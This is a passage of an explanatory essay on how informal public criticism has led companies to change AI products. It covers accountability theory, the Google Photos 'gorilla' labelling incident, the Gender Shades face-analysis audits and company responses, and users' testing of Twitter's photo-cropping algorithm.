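# How Informal Public Criticism Has Shaped AI Products

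## What informal public criticism is and how its effect can be judged

Informal public criticism is public objection to a product by people with no legal or contractual power to make the company change it. Companies release AI products to millions of people at once, and many faults are discovered only then. Researchers and ordinary users who find a fault often object through a social media post, a research paper, an open letter or an interview with a journalist. Companies have sometimes withdrawn or altered AI products after such criticism, and at other times have left them unchanged. Even when a change follows, it can be hard to tell how much the criticism contributed.

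Informal public criticism works differently from several better-known checks on companies. A regulator can fine a company or order a product off the market, and a court can award damages. Contracted testers, such as specialists hired to attack an AI model before release, work under agreements that set what they may examine and often what they may publish. Public critics lack a regulator's powers and a tester's access, but they have an audience. A private bug report goes only to the company, so the public doesn't know if the company ignores it.

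Much of this criticism begins by accident. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied cases in which people noticed harmful behaviour while using a product, then tested it further, sometimes building on each other's results. They distinguish these everyday algorithm audits from formal audits, in which researchers or other experts plan systematic tests of a system's outputs in advance. Formal audits miss some problems. One product team spent months reducing gender and racial bias in an image-captioning system, and learned only after launch that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Informal criticism can also become more formal. Small business owners who suspected the review site Yelp of bias against firms that did not advertise with it first compared notes on the site's forums, and lawsuits followed.

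### Accountability, exit and voice

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Openness alone does not meet this definition, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any forum examining it.

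An informal critic can only partly hold a company to account. Anyone can question a company on social media and judge its reply, but the company usually has no duty to reply, and the critic can't penalize it for staying silent. Bovens considers the lack of a penalty serious because the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody uses them, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He was therefore cautious about "social" accountability to interest groups, customers and the wider public, where the power to judge and punish is often missing and there may be no clearly defined body to answer to.

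Bovens's scheme leaves some room for informal critics. He counts bad publicity as an informal consequence, citing the damage it did to the image and career of the European commissioner Edith Cresson. The forum also does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, usually cannot stop the waste it exposes, but parliament reads its findings and puts pressure on the minister. A critic of an AI product similarly depends on customers, employees or legislators to put pressure on the company. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement of the same idea, allows the duty to answer to be moral or merely practical.

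Bovens had public bodies in mind, chiefly those of the European Union. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) applied his scheme to 43 disputes over AI, treating affected people, campaigners and workers as the forum. The organisations they challenged accepted demands, resisted them or found ways around them. Some denied responsibility, played down the harm, made strategic concessions or delayed. Success was often partial or reversible. The sample includes lawsuits and regulators' investigations, so applying its findings to informal criticism requires some care.

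In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that a dissatisfied customer can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When customers leave, the firm loses money but its managers learn little about what went wrong. Managers can learn the reason from complaints, but complaints cost the firm nothing directly, so they tend to work better when managers believe that the people complaining could leave. Exit can also weaken voice, because if the customers who care most about quality leave first, the firm loses its best critics.

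Informal public criticism is a form of voice, and the threat of exit behind it is often weak. A feature may come bundled with a phone or an operating system that people do not want to give up, and some critics are not customers. Still, voice and exit may matter even when few people use them. Bovens mentions school inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands who put their reports online. There was little sign that many parents complained or moved their children as a result, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to explain themselves in public.

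### Four outcomes

A company's response to criticism can take one of four forms, or combine them:

- **Rollback:** the company withdraws a feature or returns to its earlier version.
- **Redesign:** the company keeps the feature but changes how it works or who is exposed to it by default.
- **Documentation response:** the company publishes information about the product without changing the product.
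- **No change:** the product and the published information about it stay as they were.

An apology alone counts as no change. The categories do not measure how deep a change goes, and a fast, visible response can be shallow.

### Google Photos and the surface fix

In May 2015, Google released its Photos app, which sorted pictures into folders according to what they showed, such as dogs or a birthday party. The following month, according to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?* (2021), a friend sent Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, a link to some snapshots, and he noticed that the app had labeled a folder of pictures of Black people "gorillas". Alciné posted an example on Twitter. He said in The New York Times' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015) that posting in public was "a lot more efficient" than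 waiting for a response.

Within an hour and a half a Google engineer, Yonatan Zunger, had answered and promised action. By Wednesday the company had called itself "appalled and genuinely sorry" and had removed the gorilla label, along with the ability to search for gorillas. The New York Times described the removal as temporary. Zunger also spoke of longer-term work, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces, as reported in BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. Alciné wanted to know more: what kind of images and people had Google used to train the system? (Early reports did not even agree on who was in the picture. The BBC wrote of a couple, The New York Times of Alciné and a friend.)

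The temporary measure was still in place in 2018, when WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* described a test with 40,000 images. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking all four words. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported that those searches failed too, eight years after the block began.

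In the same article, two former Google employees offered an answer to Alciné's question. They said that the training images had included too few photos of Black people and that too few employees had tried the feature before launch. Blocking a word addresses neither problem, so it is a surface fix, a change that stops the visible failure but leaves its cause in place. In the terms above, Google rolled back one label and kept the rest of the feature.

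Google said that it had diversified its image collections since then, so it may have done some of the underlying work. Outsiders could not check this in the app, because the block also removed the way Alciné had found the fault. A separate Google image-labelling service showed signs of a related problem in 2020, when it tagged a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as a "gun", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*.

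In an earlier example, the scholar Safiya Umoja Noble wrote in 2012 that searching Google for "Black girls" led to pornography. The pornographic sites soon disappeared from the results, but later reporting by The Markup indicated that Google had not fixed the underlying problem.

A surface fix can still be the right decision. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the label, "at least for a while". People seldom need to search their photos for gorillas, and repeating the error even once would do real harm. That is a good argument for blocking the word immediately, but a less persuasive one for leaving users unable to judge the repair eight years later.

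### Did the criticism cause the change?

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. Google acted within days of Alciné's post, which leaves little room for other explanations. A gap of several months would leave much more, and even a short gap proves little if the company had already planned the change. Timing can also hide a real effect because, as Bovens points out, many actors expect a bad verdict and adjust beforehand. A person familiar with the matter told The New York Times that, years after the Photos incident, Google's internal testers found that its Nest home camera mistook some Black people for animals, and that the company fixed the fault before users had access to the product. Memory of the 2015 incident may have contributed to that fix. If so, timing would not reveal the effect of the earlier criticism, because no new complaint preceded the fix.

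A company's stated reason for a change is useful evidence, but it comes from an interested party. The company may credit its users to sound gracious, or avoid crediting critics so as not to encourage more of them. Specific reasons deserve more weight than general thanks. Google said that users of Ask Photos, an AI search tool in its Photos app, wanted more results, faster, for simple searches such as "beach" or "dogs". It redesigned the tool to include the older search method, a change that closely matches the complaint. *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that Google later promised a further redesign that would let users switch back to the classic search, and that the head of Photos acknowledged the complaints.

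Other pressures, such as a regulator, a lawsuit, a protest or a cost, could also explain the same decision. Pi and colleagues found that outcomes depended on how tangible the harm was, what a change would cost the organisation, whether it had an alternative and whether anyone could enforce a demand. These factors interact, so it is often impossible to tell how much each one contributed. The Google Photos case is simpler than most because the reports from that week mention no regulator or lawsuit, and Google lost little by giving up the label.

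Alciné's public post clearly set off Google's response, but nobody can say whether the publicity was necessary. The post also told Google about the error, which Zunger said was high on his list of bugs "you 'never' want to see happen". Google might have removed the label just as readily after a private report.

Comparing a criticized company with similar firms can help show whether the criticism mattered. If firms that faced no criticism made the same change at the same time, the criticism probably explains little. But criticism of one company can also influence its rivals, which makes them poor controls. The New York Times ran its 2023 test on three of Google's competitors. Amazon's app still returned results for gorillas, mixed with other primates. Microsoft's found no animals, so it is no use as a comparison. Apple's found most animals but not monkeys or apes, although the article reports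 no similar scandal at Apple. Apple might have blocked the words out of caution anyway, or its managers may have read about Google's embarrassment and acted to avoid their own. Criticism doesn't reliably influence rivals, however. NPR (2021) reported that Facebook had to answer for a similar error, six years after Google's.

### The complaints nobody hears about

All these tests require a documented dispute, and most complaints probably never become one. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) reports interviews with people who use AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance. A few who had tried to report harm to the companies were deflected, blamed or ignored. One said of negative posts that "they delete" them, which would leave very little for journalists or researchers to find.

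Criticism can look much more effective than it is if the press covers successes more often than failures. In a hypothetical case, users make 1,000 complaints and companies act on 50. If the press covers 40 of those successes and 60 of the 950 failures, the success rate among the 100 reported complaints is 40 percent, while the real rate is 5 percent.

Research collections share some of this bias. Shen and colleagues started from prominent cases they already knew and searched the news and social media for more, and they say their list of 15 is not comprehensive. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-impact disputes. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined a much larger set of 1,060 incidents and found that only 4 percent ended with a company discontinuing a product or feature. But their source also relies mainly on public reports and may favour high-profile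 cases. They add that such records can miss internal changes that organisations never disclose. Some criticism may therefore have worked without outsiders knowing.

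## Face analysis software and the published audits of 2018 and 2019

Outsiders could not check whether Google had repaired the software behind its missing "gorilla" label. Face analysis software, which guesses traits such as age or sex from a photograph, is a better-documented case. Researchers measured its errors, named the companies in the published results, and then repeated the test. The companies made the software more accurate in 2018. In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft also announced limits on police use of face recognition, but by then they faced much larger pressures than the audits.

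### The Gender Shades audit

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that some software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She later ran her profile picture through several face analysis demonstrations, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* Q&A page. Two detected no face, and two got her gender wrong. To learn whether the problem was specific to her face or more general, she and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, planned a formal audit.

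*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one existing test collection and 86.2 percent of another, so software could do badly on darker faces and still score well. The researchers therefore put together a new set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, all countries where women hold a large share of the seats. A dermatologist placed each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification with six skin types, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. Women made up 44.6 percent of the new set, and darker-skinned people 46.4 percent.

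In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product was called Face++. All three companies sold their software to developers, who built it into their own products. The task was gender classification, or labelling each face male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru objected that these two labels leave out transgender identities, but the software offered no others. A group's error rate is the share of its faces that the software mislabelled. Random guessing between two labels would be wrong about 50 percent of the time.

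Overall, Microsoft's software mislabelled 6.3 percent of the faces, Face++'s 10.0 percent and IBM's 12.1 percent. But no company's error rate for lighter-skinned men exceeded 0.8 percent, while the rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8 percent at Microsoft, 34.5 percent at Face++ and 34.7 percent at IBM. For women with the darkest of the six skin types, two of the systems had error rates of 46.5 and 46.8 percent, little better than guessing (MIT Media Lab, *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*).

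The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the European ones, which might have explained these results. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent in both respects and showed people of many skin types. In this group, Microsoft's software mislabelled only darker-skinned women, and it mislabelled 23.8 percent of them.

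The software's errors may have had causes other than skin colour itself. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) supports part of this. It reports tests that digitally changed the skin colour in photographs and, separately, cropped out the hair. Neither skin colour nor hair accounted for the gap, and the paper points instead to differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks.

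### Private notice and the companies' replies

Buolamwini sent the results to the three companies on December 19 or 22, 2017 (her accounts differ), about seven weeks before The New York Times reported them. The copy the companies received did not name them, but the published version did. This resembles a practice in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw gives the manufacturer time to fix it before making it public.

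The paper called for companies to report accuracy separately for each group and to close the gaps. On the project's page, Buolamwini also asked law enforcement not to use any face analysis system that had not gone through a public audit of this kind, and she warned that even flawless software could be abused.

IBM thanked the researchers and said it had already spent nine months on a more accurate version with different training data. It released that version 66 days after the December notice, about two weeks after the newspaper report. Microsoft replied less specifically that it took fairness seriously and had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy. Megvii, which makes Face++, had not replied by 6 February 2018, and Fortune (2018) reported in late June that the company had still not said publicly whether it would improve the software.

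Microsoft released its new version on 26 June, 189 days after the notice, and Face++ followed the next day. In its announcement, Microsoft acknowledged "recent concerns" about skin tone and linked to the Gender Shades project. Its engineers had expanded the training and test data, begun collecting more images with skin tone, sex and age in mind, and improved the classifier. The company said it had cut error rates for darker-skinned people by up to 20 times.

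### The retest

In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then at the University of Toronto, and Buolamwini checked that kind of claim by putting the same portraits through the new versions. They added two companies that Gender Shades had not named: Amazon, which was promoting its Rekognition software to police, and Kairos, a small firm whose chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported the results the following January. The table compares error rates, in percent, from the two rounds.

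| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter men, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 0.0 | not tested | 8.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 0.0 | not tested | 6.6 |

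All three named companies improved most on darker-skinned women. Microsoft almost closed its gap. IBM halved its error rate for this group but still mislabelled about one woman in six. Face++, which had said nothing publicly, improved the most, by 30.4 percentage points, so a company's public response to critics is a poor guide to how much it fixes. However, Raji and Buolamwini searched only English-language sources, and Face++'s owner, Megvii, may have said more in China. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men and many on darker-skinned women, much like the three named companies a year earlier.

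IBM had reported that its new software mislabelled only 3.46 percent of darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, far below the 16.97 percent that Raji and Buolamwini measured. Most of the difference is probably due to a confidence threshold. Face analysis software can give each answer a confidence score, and users can ignore answers that score below a chosen level. IBM counted only answers with more than 99 percent confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. In the 2017 test, IBM's software had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so a high threshold would tend to discard the faces it was most likely to mislabel.

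### How much did naming the companies matter?

Raji and Buolamwini concluded that the audit had led the named companies to prioritize the problem. The evidence for this is fairly good for Microsoft and Face++. Both released new versions within about six months of being notified, and they improved most where the audit had found the worst errors. Some of that pattern was unavoidable, because software that already made no errors on lighter-skinned men could not improve on that group. But Microsoft also described work specifically on skin tone, which closely matches the complaint.

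The audit's influence on IBM is harder to judge. By IBM's account, its work began nine months before its reply, in about May 2017, when Buolamwini and Gebru were still running their tests and had told the company nothing. IBM had an obvious interest in appearing to have found the problem first, so its account calls for some caution. Even if the account is true, the audit may have influenced the last stages of the work. IBM built its own version of the parliamentary test and reported results by sex and skin type, which it had no evident plan to do before.

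The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had tested either company's software on these portraits in 2017. If Amazon's software had mislabelled 49 percent of darker-skinned women that year, its improvement by August 2018 would have matched IBM's. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that they could not tell how fast the two companies had been improving. The companies were also not chosen at random, and Kairos certainly knew about the first audit. At best, the comparison is between companies that critics had named and companies that could read about the criticism of their rivals.

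Besides being named, the companies received the findings privately, with a publication date approaching, and then faced the press together. Any of these could have prompted their updates. Raji and Buolamwini thought competition mattered too, since a company that did nothing would look worse once its rivals had improved. Microsoft and Face++ released their updates a day apart, which fits that explanation but could easily be a coincidence.

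It is also uncertain how far the improvement extended beyond these portraits. The researchers had not given the companies the photographs, but the paper described the set in enough detail for anyone to rebuild it, as IBM did. A company could have tuned its software to portraits of politicians, and the software might not have done as well on ordinary snapshots. Raji and Buolamwini recommended testing the software on a separate balanced set to find out.

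IBM's attempt at a fix created a new problem over consent. According to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), IBM called its dealings with Buolamwini "a very fruitful relationship" and said they had informed a new database of a million varied faces. IBM took those pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The people who uploaded them had allowed others to reuse their photos, but had never agreed to help develop face recognition.

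### Amazon's objections

Amazon rejected the 2019 audit. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud computing division, called the findings "misleading". He objected mainly that the researchers had tested face analysis and drawn conclusions about face recognition. Face analysis assigns general attributes to a face, such as a beard, a smile or a gender. Face recognition, which the police used, compares two faces to see whether they belong to the same person. Wood wrote that the two rely on different technology and different training data, so errors in face analysis could not show how accurate face recognition was.

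The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, sided with Amazon on this point. Its *Note to Press* (2019) criticized journalists for treating the two as the same thing. According to WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*, Buolamwini answered that companies should check every system that analyses human faces, and that a seller with one biased product probably had others.

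Later evidence partly supported both sides. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that runs standard tests of face recognition software, published results for 189 algorithms. Many wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times more often for African American and Asian faces than for white ones. The results showed that face recognition also had a racial accuracy problem, but not how Rekognition would have performed, because Amazon had not submitted it.

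Errors in gender classification do not reliably predict errors in face matching. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes a direct test with several commercial and open-source programs. Photographs that were given the wrong gender label were somewhat less likely to produce a false match with a stranger, and more likely to produce a failure to match two pictures of the same person. For a suspect in a police search, the false match is the dangerous mistake. Amazon was therefore right that nobody could infer Rekognition's matching errors from the gender audit, though the audit still gave good reason to test for them.

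Wood also objected that the researchers had not stated a confidence threshold. Amazon had made a similar argument in July 2018, after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, compared members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of them. The ACLU had used the software's default threshold of 80 percent. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018), Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of at least 99 percent.

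Thresholds do matter, as IBM's two very different error rates show. But Amazon's recommended threshold was for matching suspects, and the audit concerned gender labels. The recommendation also depended on customers following it. The Washington County sheriff's office, an Amazon customer, told a reporter that it neither set nor used a threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

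Amazon also said that the researchers had used an old version of Rekognition, which it had improved significantly in November 2018. It tested the new version on more than 12,000 pictures of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in gender classification between ethnicities. Wood gave no error rates and did not say how well the new version classified darker-skinned women. The November update suggests that Amazon was changing the product before Raji and Buolamwini publicly named it, perhaps in response to the ACLU or as routine maintenance.

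### The researchers' letter

In the spring of 2019, a group of AI researchers published an open letter that answered Amazon's objections and asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement. Metz and Singer, in *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology*, counted at least 25 signatories, some of them from Amazon's competitors Google, Facebook and Microsoft. More people signed later, and Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* put the number at about 45. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* noted that the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division.

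The letter moved the argument from accuracy to the law, raising an objection that better software would not satisfy. The signatories wrote that no law or required standard ensured that police would use Rekognition without infringing civil liberties, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology*. Buolamwini herself demanded that Amazon immediately halt the use of face analysis and recognition in policing and government surveillance, and that it submit the models its customers were using to NIST, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*.

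Amazon kept selling to the police, although the researchers and others had asked it to stop. In *ACLU Comment on Letter from Top A.I. Experts*, the ACLU of Northern California welcomed the researchers to a "chorus" that already included consumers, shareholders, policymakers and civil rights organisations. In May 2019 Amazon's shareholders voted down a proposal to halt sales to governments. The same month, San Francisco banned its city departments, including the police, from using face recognition, and a House of Representatives committee heard Buolamwini (2019) testify on what she called the hidden dangers of face analysis. The audits were beginning to reach people with power over companies, but Amazon's policy had not changed by the start of 2020.

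### The protests of 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against racism and police violence spread across the United States. Three companies then announced decisions within four days of each other:

- **IBM, 8 June:** It said that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition or analysis software.
- **Amazon, 10 June:** It paused police use of Rekognition's face recognition for one year.
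- **Microsoft, 11 June:** It said that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law governed the technology. It also said that it had not been selling to them, so the announcement changed little in practice.

IBM rolled back its product, while Amazon kept its own and stopped one group of customers from using it for one purpose. The companies also gave different reasons. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress opposing the use of any technology for "mass surveillance, racial profiling, violations of basic human rights and freedoms", as quoted in Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program*. Amazon said only that it hoped a year would give Congress time to write suitable rules, and conceded nothing about the audit.

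The timing strongly suggests that the protests prompted these decisions. Gender Shades was more than two years old by then, and Amazon had resisted the researchers' letter for 14 months, but it reversed itself 16 days after Floyd's murder. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, had good reason to credit the audits, but its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* linked the decisions to Floyd's murder and the public's growing resistance to biometric surveillance.

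But the protests do not explain why the companies chose face recognition. The marchers mainly demanded changes to policing, and technology companies sold police many other things, including cloud storage and data analysis. Quartz saw IBM's decision as a reaction to the protests, but also as the end of a much longer process that it traced partly to Gender Shades. This seems the most plausible reading, because by June 2020 the audits, the ACLU's campaign and the NIST results had made face recognition the best-known example of a racially biased police technology. That made it an obvious product to give up for a company that wanted to respond quickly to the protests.

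Comparison with other suppliers supports this only weakly. Clearview AI, which built a face recognition service largely for police, went through the same protests but had not been examined in either audit, and it kept selling. It also depended on police customers in a way that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft did not. According to press accounts at the time, face recognition brought IBM little revenue, so the revenue at stake may explain the difference equally well. Amazon would probably have kept selling through the summer of 2020 without the protests, but it is much less certain whether it would have paused sales without the audits.

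### What happened to the limits

Congress passed no face recognition law in the year that Amazon had allowed, and in May 2021 the company extended its pause indefinitely. The pause is narrower than its publicity suggested. Under Amazon's service terms, it covers police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing persons. Other government work with Rekognition could continue. By early 2024, a US Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project, then in its first stage, to use the software to search lawfully acquired images for items such as weapons.

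IBM's withdrawal also had limits. The Algorithmic Justice League wrote that IBM no longer produces face recognition or analysis software, but in 2023 IBM took on a contract of about £54.7 million for a British government biometrics system that includes matching faces for police and immigration officers. IBM said the work was consistent with its 2020 promise because the system was not for mass surveillance. The wording of the promise makes that position defensible, since Krishna had ruled out "general purpose" products and certain uses, but people who understood the announcement as a complete exit from the field would reasonably feel misled.

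Microsoft kept its ban on US police departments, and in 2022 it announced that it would stop offering software that infers gender, age or emotion from a face. Existing customers lost access in 2023, five years after Microsoft had improved the gender classifier that the audits tested. Objections to gender labels themselves may deserve more of the credit for this than the audits do. Google had dropped labels such as "man" and "woman" from its image-tagging service in 2020, and Berkman Klein Center's *Microsoft, IBM, and Amazon are under pressure to drop gender labels* (2020) describes the resulting pressure on its rivals. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a researcher quoted there, argued that software should not classify people at all without their consent, an objection that equal error rates would not address.

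None of these promises covered the companies that supplied much of the police market. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after a face recognition search misidentified him. The software did not come from any of the three companies that later announced limits. Amazon and Microsoft wrote their restrictions into their terms of service, which they can change without outside approval. Repeating the original audit has also become difficult. The Algorithmic Justice League no longer shares the parliamentary portraits because European privacy law now protects many of them. On the fifth anniversary of Gender Shades, it offered the companies' original 2017 results instead.

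## Twitter's automatic photo cropping

Over a single weekend in September 2020, users of Twitter, now called X, tested the program that cropped their photos, using whatever pictures they had to hand. Their evidence was much weaker than that of a formal audit like Buolamwini and Gebru's, which tested companies' software on carefully chosen portraits, and some of their results contradicted others. Even so, Twitter's phone apps stopped cropping most photos within eight months, and the company published a study of its own software.

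### How the software chose a crop

Twitter cropped the photos in its timeline to keep them a consistent size and let users see more posts at a glance. At first the software centred each preview on the most prominent face, but many photos contain no face, and the detector missed some faces and found others where there were none. In 2018 the company switched to saliency, a measure of how likely people are to look at each part of a picture, as Twitter's *Smart Auto Cropping of Images* explains. People tend to look at faces, text, animals and areas of high contrast. Researchers measure saliency by tracking viewers' eyes, and Twitter's engineers trained a neural network on such recordings to predict where people would look in a new photo.

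The software divided a photo into a grid, gave every point a saliency score and took the highest-scoring point as its focus. For each preview shape, it trimmed either the width or the height while keeping that point in the frame. If the left and right halves of the photo had almost the same scores, it cropped around the centre instead. None of these steps identified anyone, so the American privacy group EPIC was wrong to describe the software as facial recognition in *Zoom, Twitter Failures Highlight Discriminatory Impact of Facial Recognition* (2020).

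Cropping around the single highest-scoring point meant that a tiny difference in scores could decide who always appeared in the preview. If two faces in a photo scored 0.51 and 0.49, every preview of that photo would show the first face and leave out the second. In Twitter's own study, *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) called this effect "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value.

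### A thread about Zoom

On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a doctoral student at the University of Victoria in Canada, tweeted that Zoom removed a Black colleague's head whenever the colleague turned on a virtual background. Madland, who is white, posted screenshots of both men side by side and noticed that Twitter's preview showed only him. He flipped the image horizontally, but the preview still showed only him.

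The next day a programmer, Tony Arcieri, posted what became the best-known test. PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) describes two strips, each about 600 pixels wide and 3,000 high, with Barack Obama at one end, the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at the other and a long white gap between them. The preview could fit only one face, and the software left out Obama in both strips, whichever end he was at. Within two days users had retweeted the post more than 76,000 times.

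Some users suspected that the software had focused on McConnell because of his red tie. Arcieri swapped McConnell's and Obama's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. The suspicion was reasonable, though. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane later ran the same picture through Apple and Google products for *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*. Apple's focused on the red tie, and Google's picked Obama.

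Other people tested the cropping with newsreaders, stock photos, dogs and two characters from *The Simpsons*, and varied the backgrounds, clothing and sharpness. Most of the crops focused on the lighter-skinned face, according to Hackaday's *Community Testing Suggests Bias in Twitter's Cropping Algorithm* (2020).

### How users divided the work

Nobody organised these tests. Shen and colleagues describe everyday audits as having four stages: someone notices a fault, others draw attention to it, users propose and test explanations, and the company or someone else may act. The stages can overlap, as they did here, because users had to tweet a picture to test the software, which also told their followers about the problem.

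For *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) collected 11,323 tweets about the cropping from 10,160 people. Activity peaked on 21 September, three days after Madland's thread, and about 94 percent of the participants tweeted only once. The researchers hand-labelled 1,800 tweets from this and three similar cases and trained a program to sort the rest into five roles.

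| Role | What the tweets did | Share of tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Expressed anger, surprise or amusement | 69.2 |
| Evidence collection | Posted results for or against an explanation | 9.7 |
| Contextualization | Connected the fault to wider social or technical issues | 8.1 |
| Hypothesizing | Proposed an explanation or a new test | 5.7 |
| Amplification | Shared news articles or tagged other people | 4.7 |

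Only about 15 percent of the tweets proposed or tested an explanation, but seven of the ten people who tweeted most had a research or technical background. Li and colleagues argue that the angry one-line tweets were useful too, because they helped draw journalists' and the company's attention to the problem. This is plausible, but counting tweets can't show which of them influenced Twitter.

An earlier complaint about the same software is a better test of whether attention mattered. In January 2019 the news site VentureBeat tweeted a photo of two women and two men, and the preview cut off the women's heads but not the men's. A user pointed this out, but few others joined in and nothing changed. Shen and colleagues found that the people who began the 2019 and 2020 complaints had similarly large followings, so fame does not explain the difference. They suggest that the 2020 tests were easier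 to copy and adapt, and that the Black Lives Matter protests had made people more alert to racial bias. The comparison supports the view that attention mattered, since a known fault remained for 20 months while few people were discussing it. But this is only one comparison, and the two complaints concerned different faults.

### What a pair of pictures can prove

A single mislabelled photo was enough to show the fault in Google's app, because no photo of a Black person should ever be labelled "gorilla". One crop can't establish bias in the same way. If only one of two faces fits, the software has to leave someone out, and even-handed software would still leave out the Black person about half the time. Shen and colleagues therefore distinguish faults that a single example can establish from those that require comparing many examples.

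The viral tests had other weaknesses. Two portraits differ in lighting, expression and contrast as well as skin colour, and swapping the ties controls only for the ties. Users also chose which results to post, and a crop that showed the Black face made a less interesting tweet.

Within hours of the first complaints, Vinay Prabhu, who later helped compare Twitter's software with Apple's and Google's, tried to avoid these problems. He tweeted 92 pairs of faces from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection with standard lighting and poses. Gizmodo reported that the previews showed the Black face in 52 of them. This seemed to contradict the viral examples, but 92 pairs are too few to settle the question, because unbiased software would often produce a split as uneven as 52 to 40 by chance.

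Twitter had made a similar mistake before launch. It tested 200 pairs for each comparison, such as white and Black faces, and found no racial or gender bias, according to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). With 200 pairs, chance can move the result about 7 percentage points either way. By the usual statistical standard, such a test would miss a true preference of 54 to 46 roughly four times in five. Twitter conceded that it should have published its method at launch so that outsiders could reproduce the analysis. They might well have noticed how small the samples were.

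### Twitter's own study

Twitter's chief design officer, Dantley Davis, wrote that weekend that the problem was "100% our fault", according to Goforth's *Twitter’s photo algorithm has been cropping out Black people*. On 1 October the company promised further tests and more control for users. It published the results and the code on 19 May 2021, eight months after Madland's thread.

Yee and colleagues used 4,073 photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that records people's sex and ethnic background. They compared Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they picked one photo from each group at random, joined the two side by side and recorded which person the highest-scoring point fell on. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups, which reduced the margin of error to about one percentage point.

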